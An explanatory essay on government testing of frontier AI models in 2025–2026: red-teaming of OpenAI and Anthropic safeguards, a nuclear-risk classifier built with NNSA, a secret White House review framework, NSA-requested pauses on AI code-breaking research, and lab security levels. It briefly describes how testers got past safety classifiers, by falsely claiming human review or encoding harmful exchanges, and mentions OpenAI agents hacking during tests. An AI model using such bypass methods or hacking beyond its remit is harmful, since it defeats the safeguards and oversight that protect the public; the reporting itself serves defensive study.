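The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons before release. From May to August 2025 it looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards and let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained some of its filters in response. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and they set off so many warnings while developing them that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker first.

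Anthropic let the US and UK governments attack its constitutional classifiers, filters meant to detect attempts to get dangerous help from its models. Testers bypassed early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic fixed the weakness. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the filters because blocking one encoding would have left others available (Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

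Both labs published these accounts on the same day, and both had reason to choose flattering examples. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed the work in general terms and referred readers to the companies for details. Neither company described a finding that delayed a launch or a serious flaw that it could not fix. Still, the repairs are specific, and the labs' own testers and outside specialists had missed these flaws.

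### A nuclear filter that needed state secrets

OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle hire better hackers, but neither can get classified knowledge of nuclear weapons through hiring. A lab that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a bomb needs to know which questions are worrying, and some of the information needed to identify them is classified.

Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for U.S. nuclear weapons, to test whether its models would share dangerous nuclear information. NNSA staff began trying to get such information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested its successor. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top-secret environment.

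After a year of these tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about weapons from those about power plants, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as worrying or harmless.

Checking the classifier was difficult because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' chats. Anthropic therefore invented test conversations based on examples from NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

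Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. The only errors were missed worrying conversations, so if s is the share of worrying conversations in the test, 1 − 0.052s = 0.962, and s is about 0.73. A set of 300 would have contained about 220 worrying conversations and 80 harmless ones.

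A classifier that wrongly flags none of 80 harmless examples could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter, because almost all real conversations are harmless. If 10 conversations in a million were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms along with 9 or 10 correct flags.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic, flagging conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who had deliberately entered worrying prompts without knowing it was running. That is a fairer test than the invented set, but Anthropic gave no count.

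The exchange required little of either side. NNSA got monitoring of a widely used AI system without reading the public's chats, and Anthropic got a list it could not have written itself. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the government had no formal process for restricting a release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave Mythos to a limited group of organizations so that they could look for flaws in their software first. It released a public version with more safeguards in June.

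A bank with early access to Mythos in April could find and fix a flaw in its payment system before criminals had a comparable tool, while a bank outside the program would have to start later. Anthropic decided which organizations got this advantage.

Trump promised on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, but 15 months later his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Days after CAISI announced its three new agreements in May, it deleted the notice at the request of the White House, which thought the notice would conflict with a planned executive order (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

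### The draft that Trump dropped

Trump was due to sign that order on May 21, and the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, although the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to go further and make testing mandatory. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the episode as a failure of process, because one phone call could undo an order that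 imposed no duty on any company.

The leaked draft would have let developers give the government access for 90 days before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that labs had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, about six models would be under test at any time with 90-day reviews, compared with two with 30-day reviews. CAISI has roughly 30 employees, so even if all of them worked only on testing, it would have five people per model with 90-day reviews and 15 with 30-day reviews.

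The order that Trump signed on June 2 had the 30-day window.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to build the testing system. The Treasury, NSA and CISA were to lead the work, in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House advisers.

The system starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and others. If the tests were public, a lab could train its model to do badly on them, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities worry the government. But secrecy also prevents a lab from predicting the result, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

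Under the order, developers can then ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect its confidentiality and the lab's intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners, the organizations that may use the model before its general release.

The 30 days run only until the lab gives the model to trusted partners, and the public may wait longer. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before its public release. For example, a lab that gives officials a model on September 1 could give it to trusted partners on October 1 and, if they need six weeks to repair their systems, release it to everyone in mid-November.

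The main change from Project Glasswing is that officials now help choose the partners. They may know better than a lab which water companies or banks foreign hackers plan to attack. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, warned that this power would let officials favor some companies over others, especially when the benchmark behind it is secret.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the testing section may "be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or approval before release, so officials cannot cite the order as their authority to block a model. They can still use powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did later in June with its export-control letter to Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a lab that waited 60 days for an answer could not sue under it.

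The test covers only hacking. A model that could help design a virus but had modest hacking skills would not qualify under the order's text, although CAISI or NNSA could still test it under a separate agreement.

### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework in early August and presented it on August 4 to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying the White House did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished five weeks later.

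Press accounts describe only part of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models (those that customers can use only through the developer) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. A source told Nolan that officials had not defined either condition. The framework asks labs to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

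During the review, labs are to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. These restrictions could be a significant burden for a lab that uses its newest model to write code and do research. They could also reduce the risk of an unreleased model doing harm inside the company that built it, which earlier proposals mostly ignored. Hacking by OpenAI's agents during tests earlier in the year involved an unreleased model.

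Officials exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models. A lab can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them. The government would have trouble getting the strongest Chinese open models for review, but it could have invited American developers to submit theirs.

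Some smaller developers fear the exemption. A hospital choosing between a closed model that the government has examined and an open one that it has not may prefer the closed model, even if both are equally safe. Companies that work with open models told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit them voluntarily. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

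The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

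The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. Officials could publish the time limits, the confidentiality terms and the method for choosing trusted partners without revealing any test questions. They may have other reasons for keeping these details private, such as avoiding commitments while the system is new, but have not given any publicly.

### Who does the testing

CAISI has the agreements with the labs, but its position has weakened. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gold's sources said the White House also told it to stay out of interagency meetings. Some officials want to route the testing through NSA. Others object that only CAISI has the right staff and that NSA's secrecy rules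 would complicate the work.

CAISI has also had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months in the job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House to bring them closer to decisions on AI (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)).

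Critics told the Associated Press that the move could let politics shape the center's findings, perhaps to the benefit of the companies it tests. Supporters expected it to bring the center more influence and money. The center's location also affects what the government may do with a test result. A technical office in the Commerce Department can tell a lab about a flaw and take no further action, while a White House adviser can also ask for a delay.

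The administration also asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Complying would have deprived the labs of some of their most productive testers.

### Reported rejections

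It is unclear when the framework began to operate. In late August, NSA's deputy director spoke about wanting access to every model but did not confirm that any lab had submitted one through the framework, according to Defense One.

The only report of rejected models is VandeHei's Axios article of December 6. He attributed the rejections to "the administration". His only claim about NSA itself was that it occasionally slows unreleased models. He did not explain the decisions or mention the framework.

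Some of the models VandeHei left unnamed may already be publicly known. In June, the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to partners it had approved. Both companies later released their models widely. But he also wrote that NSA's scrutiny went further than the public knew, which suggests there were other cases.

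"Rejected" is also ambiguous. It could mean that officials told a lab it should not launch a model and the lab complied, which would have had nearly the same effect as denying a license. It could also mean that officials decided not to use a model on government networks, as any customer might.

### Voluntary testing or licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly describes a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

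A comparison with an ordinary licensing law, such as the rules for approving a new drug, shows how far the charge holds.

| | Ordinary licensing law | The 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does a firm have to apply? | Yes | No |
| Can it read the standard? | Yes | The threshold is classified and the rules are unpublished |
| Is there a penalty for release without approval? | Yes, such as a fine or a ban | None in the order |
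| Can it challenge a decision? | Yes, usually in court | It has no rights under the order |

Unlike a drug company, an AI lab can legally skip government review. But a lab that doubts it could do so in practice is worse off than a drug company, because it bears the delay without a published standard or a right to appeal. Such doubt is reasonable when the government has recently used export controls against one developer. None of the public accounts describes a lab that launched a model over the administration's objection, which would be the clearest evidence that labs can refuse.

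Frazier and Rozenshtein made the opposite case in May, when the order seemed dead. They argued that without a framework, officials would still intervene, but through private calls and on terms that changed each time. They described this alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless," a phrase from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. They also argued that a serious AI attack would then push an unprepared White House into overreacting.

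Events in June partly supported them. Trump had signed the order, but the framework did not yet exist, and within weeks the administration improvised different responses to Anthropic and OpenAI. The order's clause against licensing prevented neither action, so a voluntary process does not by itself stop officials from improvising.

Their argument is strongest for a framework with stable rules that companies and the public can contest. A 30-day limit is better than a request with no end date, and a lab that has read the framework at least knows what officials expect. But smaller labs that were not at the August meeting don't, and Congress and the courts cannot easily check whether officials keep to the limit. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to regulate advanced AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work "where it can be seen and questioned".

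Some labs would accept a real government licensing power if it came with rules. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models, according to 高, while OpenAI wants a single national standard set by Congress. Large companies can afford such a system more easily than smaller rivals, so their support doesn't prove it would be fair. But it does suggest that these two labs, which have the longest experience of voluntary testing, object more to not knowing the terms of government review than to the review itself.

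## Government requests to hold back research

Officials sometimes ask researchers to keep a result unpublished, submit a paper for review, or stop working on a subject. These requests differ from model testing, where the lab still expects to release the model. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked three AI labs to pause research that could help break the encryption protecting the internet.

Holding back research is also an exchange, but researchers may find it hard to estimate what they are giving up. Scientists earn jobs and reputations by publishing first, and a rival may publish while they wait. In return, the state can promise them credit later, advise them on which results are dangerous, or drop plans for a law that would force them to keep quiet. American physicists who held back papers on nuclear fission in 1940 received credit after the war. American cryptographers agreed to a voluntary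 review in 1981, when the NSA wanted a law restricting publication.

### Physicists and nuclear fission

German chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, so a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb seemed possible. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues in the United States and Europe to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay a paper. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its neutron measurements that spring, and the Americans then published theirs.

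A second attempt, in 1940, relied on the journals, though no law required anyone to cooperate. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the National Research Council, a body of scientists that advised the government, set up a committee to control publication. The council did so, and the mathematician Luther Eisenhart chaired the committee while Breit ran its subcommittee on fission. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, editors who doubted whether a paper on fission should appear sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other members for their opinions.

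Smyth judged the arrangement very successful at preventing publication. The physicists also kept their claims to priority. In January 1941, for example, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent *Physical Review* a letter on the discovery of the element later named plutonium, and the journal printed it in 1946 with the original date.

It is harder to tell how much the secrecy slowed Germany. Fermi's group found in 1940 that graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and kept the result to itself. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it would not work. The German program relied on heavy water, which was scarce. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have noticed his mistake. But some historians think the German army already knew that purer graphite would work and found it too expensive.

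Secrecy also failed to stop others from reaching the same ideas. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element from uranium. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

The 1940 agreement shows that voluntary restraint can keep results out of print when a few journals control publication and most of the scientists fear the same enemy. Fission research continued in secret, soon with government money, so the United States lost little by not publishing.

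### NSA and academic cryptography

Cryptographers had less reason to cooperate with NSA in the 1970s. Researchers at Stanford and MIT had just invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. It relies on calculations that are quick to do but very slow to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. Until then, government agencies had done most research on codes, and they expected to keep control of it. According to CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, NSA first tried to prevent publication of cryptography research and later turned to export controls and to influencing standards.

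In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that publishing cryptography research could break the law on arms exports. The next year the government used a patent secrecy order to forbid George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, from discussing an encryption device he had invented. It withdrew the order after protests. The Justice Department had advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

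NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked universities to help find a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, brought together the Public Cryptography Study Group, made up mainly of academics nominated by scientific societies. NSA favored a law that would let it review papers before publication and punish authors who did not comply. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system instead.

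An author would send NSA a manuscript while also sending it to a journal or colleagues. NSA would review it promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes or delay it wanted. If the author disagreed, a five-member committee would advise both sides. NSA's director would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could publish regardless of the committee's advice.

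Davida was the only dissenter. He argued that restraints would damage civilian research and the security of ordinary data systems, while foreign researchers moved ahead. He also thought cryptography overlapped too much with mathematics and computer science for NSA to control it without affecting both.

During the 1980s, NSA asked for changes to only a few of the papers that authors submitted, so an author with a routine result risked little by sending it in. The review was least effective when NSA objected. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle and agreed not to publish it after NSA asked. John Gilmore, a computer activist, got a copy and posted it on the internet.

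The system faded as the field became larger and more international. Foreign researchers had no reason to submit their work to an American intelligence agency, and holding back a paper made little difference if someone in another country could publish the same idea. Davida's side largely won without a formal decision. His main worry, that review would cripple the field, did not come true, partly because researchers could easily ignore the review.

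### What the AI labs found

An AI lab could still publish new attacks on encryption in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two that researchers had found with its Mythos Preview model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST, the federal standards agency, was considering HAWK for its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. The model did the work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other attack worked on a version of AES, a common cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic showed the findings to the US government before it published them.

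More serious findings followed, and the labs kept those private. VandeHei reported that at least three labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei dated these conversations back to the summer and relied on unnamed sources.

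The labs have since confirmed part of it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, but the post-quantum standards do not have them.

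Neither the companies nor the government has said which methods are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the outside guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from NSA's guidance that the secret might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key cryptography, without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one of these curves was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

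The best published attack on such a curve using ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. A 2^100-step attack would be about 270 million times faster, and a cryptographer could fairly call the curve broken. But a system performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. The attack would pose little danger to ordinary users until someone improved it, which is why further research on it worries officials.

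### The pauses

Press reports of the pauses came out within a week, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. The New York Times then reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and VandeHei and Reuters followed on December 6.

The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). The fullest account of the pauses is a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of its two unnamed sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Both said that Google brought its cryptography research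 almost to a standstill in November and that OpenAI had paused too.

The dates are somewhat uncertain. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, places NSA's order in the week before December 6, after all three pauses he describes had begun. He was summarizing the Reuters story, so the earlier dates are more reliable. VandeHei's sources did not make clear whether every lab had complied.

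The pause evidently did not cover everything. On November 30, nearly two months into the reported pause, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. It may have finished the work before the pause, or NSA may have been concerned only with attacks on older methods. Outside cryptographers found the results interesting but no threat to systems in use.

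### The public warning

On December 2, NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a press release quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that NSA's guidance also told operators to remove several encryption methods not approved for government use, some of them common on websites.

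In a calmer joint statement the same day, NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office confirmed the labs' disclosures but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the call to upgrade. VandeHei wrote that the warning came sooner than the labs had expected, and that all three welcomed it.

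Anthropic and OpenAI went further on December 5, saying they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule. They did not mention a pause or a request from NSA.

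The companies' statement leaves the main claims about the pause to unnamed sources.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Labs found weaknesses and told the government | On the record, from Anthropic, OpenAI and NSA |
| Labs limited access to the findings and kept their methods secret | On the record, from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| NSA asked labs to pause research | Unnamed sources, in several news reports |
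| Anthropic paused in October | One unnamed source, in Geo News |
| Google and OpenAI paused | Two unnamed sources, in Geo News |
| NSA has proposed new rules | The same two sources |

Several news organizations reported the NSA's request, which makes the account fairly credible, though they may have relied on some of the same sources. Of the three companies, only OpenAI responded to Reuters, and it pointed to the joint statement.

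### The proposed rules

Reuters' sources said that NSA had shown AI companies draft rules. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work would need US security clearances. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. NSA would also see any significant code-breaking result before anyone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced limits on customers the day before, so a rule on that might change little for them. In July, Anthropic had also shown results to officials first. But under the draft, the lab might no longer have a choice.

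The clearance proposal would change more. The government often requires clearances for work on its own secrets but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Approval usually takes months, so a lab's cryptography team could be unable to work while it waited. Non-American researchers might lose access to their own work.

Reuters could not determine whether NSA intended the rules as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography. If the rules became binding, they would be the strictest American limits on the field since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

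### The case for restraint

Companies and governments need time to replace weak encryption. A bank, for example, has to find every program that uses an old method, switch it to a new one, and check that its partners' systems still work. If a practical attack became possible before this work was finished, criminals could read private messages or forge the signatures that prove a software update is genuine.

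Theft, which intelligence officials feared from China, makes the problem worse because even unpublished results could be stolen. If a lab's network is poorly defended, keeping a result secret may protect the public less than not doing the research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that deciding "who sees what when" was properly the government's job. He described encryption as a special case, so his remark does not show that he would accept similar control over other research. OpenAI depends on the government's goodwill, which may have influenced what he said, but he could have avoided the subject, as his company did when Reuters asked for comment.

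The benefit of a pause depends on how far behind foreign labs are. Suppose replacing the vulnerable technology takes 12 months from the public warning, an American lab could turn the known weakness into a practical attack by month 4, and a foreign rival working alone could do so by month 7. If the American lab continues and a spy copies its work at once, attackers have 8 months before replacement is complete, compared with 5 if the lab pauses. With a 25% chance of theft, the pause shortens the dangerous period by about three weeks on average (0.25 × 3 months).

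In general, the expected time gained by a pause is the chance of theft multiplied by the lead over the rival. A Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models were only about 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also held for code-breaking, a pause could protect the public from theft for about three months at most. A longer pause would make sense only if foreign labs were further behind on cryptography or were not working on it.

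A pause also can't protect messages that a foreign state has already copied. The state can read them once it has a working attack, even if the encryption has since been replaced. A pause does more to protect future messages and signatures, because a forged signature is useless once computers stop accepting the old method.

### The case against it

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The history of fission partly supports him, since German and Soviet physicists reached some of the same conclusions without seeing the withheld papers. But officials may want only a head start, which does not require a monopoly. His objection is therefore stronger against permanent rules than against a pause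 of a few months.

Even a short pause can shrink a lab's lead. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, which would be about two-thirds of a 90-day lead. Its researchers may have worked on other subjects during the pause, so the company probably lost less than that overall. In cryptography, however, a foreign lab could have caught up and found a weakness that American defenders did not yet know about.

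Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argued in December that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, where they also defended testing models for cryptographic skill because early discovery gives defenders time to act. The companies can withhold their methods and still agree with her, since she favors careful disclosure. But she opposes pausing the research itself, so the citation may be a mild protest against the NSA's request.

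Defenders also need code-breaking research to check the replacements. In July, before the reported pauses, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was choosing new standards and every failed attack would give people more reason to trust them. Anthropic, for example, weakened HAWK before anyone depended on it. If a lab stops this research now, companies could spend years moving to a method with a flaw that an AI model would have found in 60 hours.

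NSA's interest in breaking codes complicates its request, since a first look would give it new ways to read foreign messages. Soghoian told Reuters that with NSA you never know whether it is "the sword or the shield calling the shots". He also asked whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, but offered no evidence that it did. Only people with access to classified information can answer that question.

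He complained more strongly about how the secrecy affected everyone else. He believed the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep quiet, while NIST's only statement, on December 3, named no algorithms. Companies had to plan expensive upgrades based on rumors. Soghoian feared a rushed replacement that could take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and should treat the upgrade as a strategic priority rather than an emergency. A clearer statement from NIST might have helped companies choose between the two views, but naming the affected method would also have shown attackers where to look.

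### What the precedents can settle

The 1940 and 1981 arrangements both concerned publication. Physicists kept studying fission, and cryptographers kept studying codes while they waited for NSA's comments. The reported pauses stopped research, so neither case shows what happens to a field that stops work for months. The pauses most resemble the 1940 case in their small number of participants, because three American labs are easier to coordinate than thousands of academics. But like cryptographers in the 1980s, those labs have foreign competitors that never agreed to any restrictions.

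The three cases also differ in who decides. Scientists designed and ran the fission review. The 1981 plan gave NSA's critics a published procedure and a committee on which NSA chose only two of the five members. Reports on the 2026 proposals describe no similar way to challenge the agency. In 1981 an author who disagreed with NSA could publish anyway, but Reuters could not establish whether an AI lab would have that choice.

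## What AI labs gain

AI labs gain most from a partnership when the government can help against attackers they cannot stop alone, mainly foreign intelligence services. Leading labs have the money and engineers to keep out ordinary criminals, but intelligence services are much harder to stop.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a lab at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

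| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, records of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside specialists |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
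| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks for work on the weights |

The hardware limit at Level 4 works because weights are large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy it, which gives the lab time to notice.

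RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees. Experts then rated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, one for each security level. A defense generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for the state hackers at Levels 4 and 5. The experts agreed much less about what these hackers can do than about what criminals can do, so the highest levels are the least certain.

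### Where the labs stand

According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, no lab publicly states its security level. Anthropic has, however, described its protections in some detail. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter in-house standard, meant to stop criminals, corporate spies, most employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic does not promise that the standard will stop a state that singles out the company.

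The commentator Zvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the newer policy keeps the same standard for Anthropic's own models but names the stricter RAND Level 4 in its recommendations for all labs. He thought a company should try hard to do at least what it wants everyone to do.

An outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at roughly RAND's Level 3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. The essay also lists breaches that did not require a state attacker. In 2023 a hacker reportedly stole private information about OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but Level 3 already requires suppliers to be about as secure as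 the lab itself. Anthropic could have fixed that weakness without government help.

Level 5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for AI data centers that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, thinks labs will not reach Level 5 by ordinary effort. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program, partly because AI models will make weaker attackers more dangerous.

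### What a lab cannot buy

A lab can buy threat reports from security companies, hire former intelligence officers and exchange warnings with other labs, but it can't lawfully intercept a foreign spy agency's messages. This matters when choosing between Levels 4 and 5, because the choice depends on whether a state has made the lab a top priority, and the best evidence of that is usually secret.

For a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in government, the AI industry and cybersecurity about where officials could help. One industry expert complained that the government mostly sends technical data, which firms can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. The researchers suggested giving threats to labs a higher priority in the framework that guides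 American intelligence collection.

A lab's background check can cover a candidate's criminal record, degrees and former employers, but the lab cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy service. Mitch and colleagues described three ways the government could help. It could grant clearances to people in sensitive jobs, but only to US citizens. It could instead run part of a clearance investigation and tell the lab what it found. That might work for foreign employees too, although officials would need new legal authority. Or the lab could submit names and receive only a pass or fail result.

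Chemical plants checked workers against the government's terrorist watchlist until the program's legal authority expired in 2023. The checks found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But watchlists can contain mistakes, and they miss employees who are careless or short of money.

Vetting may matter even more for research ideas than for weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to the methods that labs use to train better models. An employee could give away some of these methods in a brief conversation, which hardware limits on outgoing data can't prevent.

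Labs can hire people to attack their networks, and several have their own teams for this. Government testers can also copy attack methods known only from classified intelligence, and they can spend longer on a test. CISA's testers spent eight months on one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But CISA lost some of these testers in 2025, and military teams are short of staff as well.

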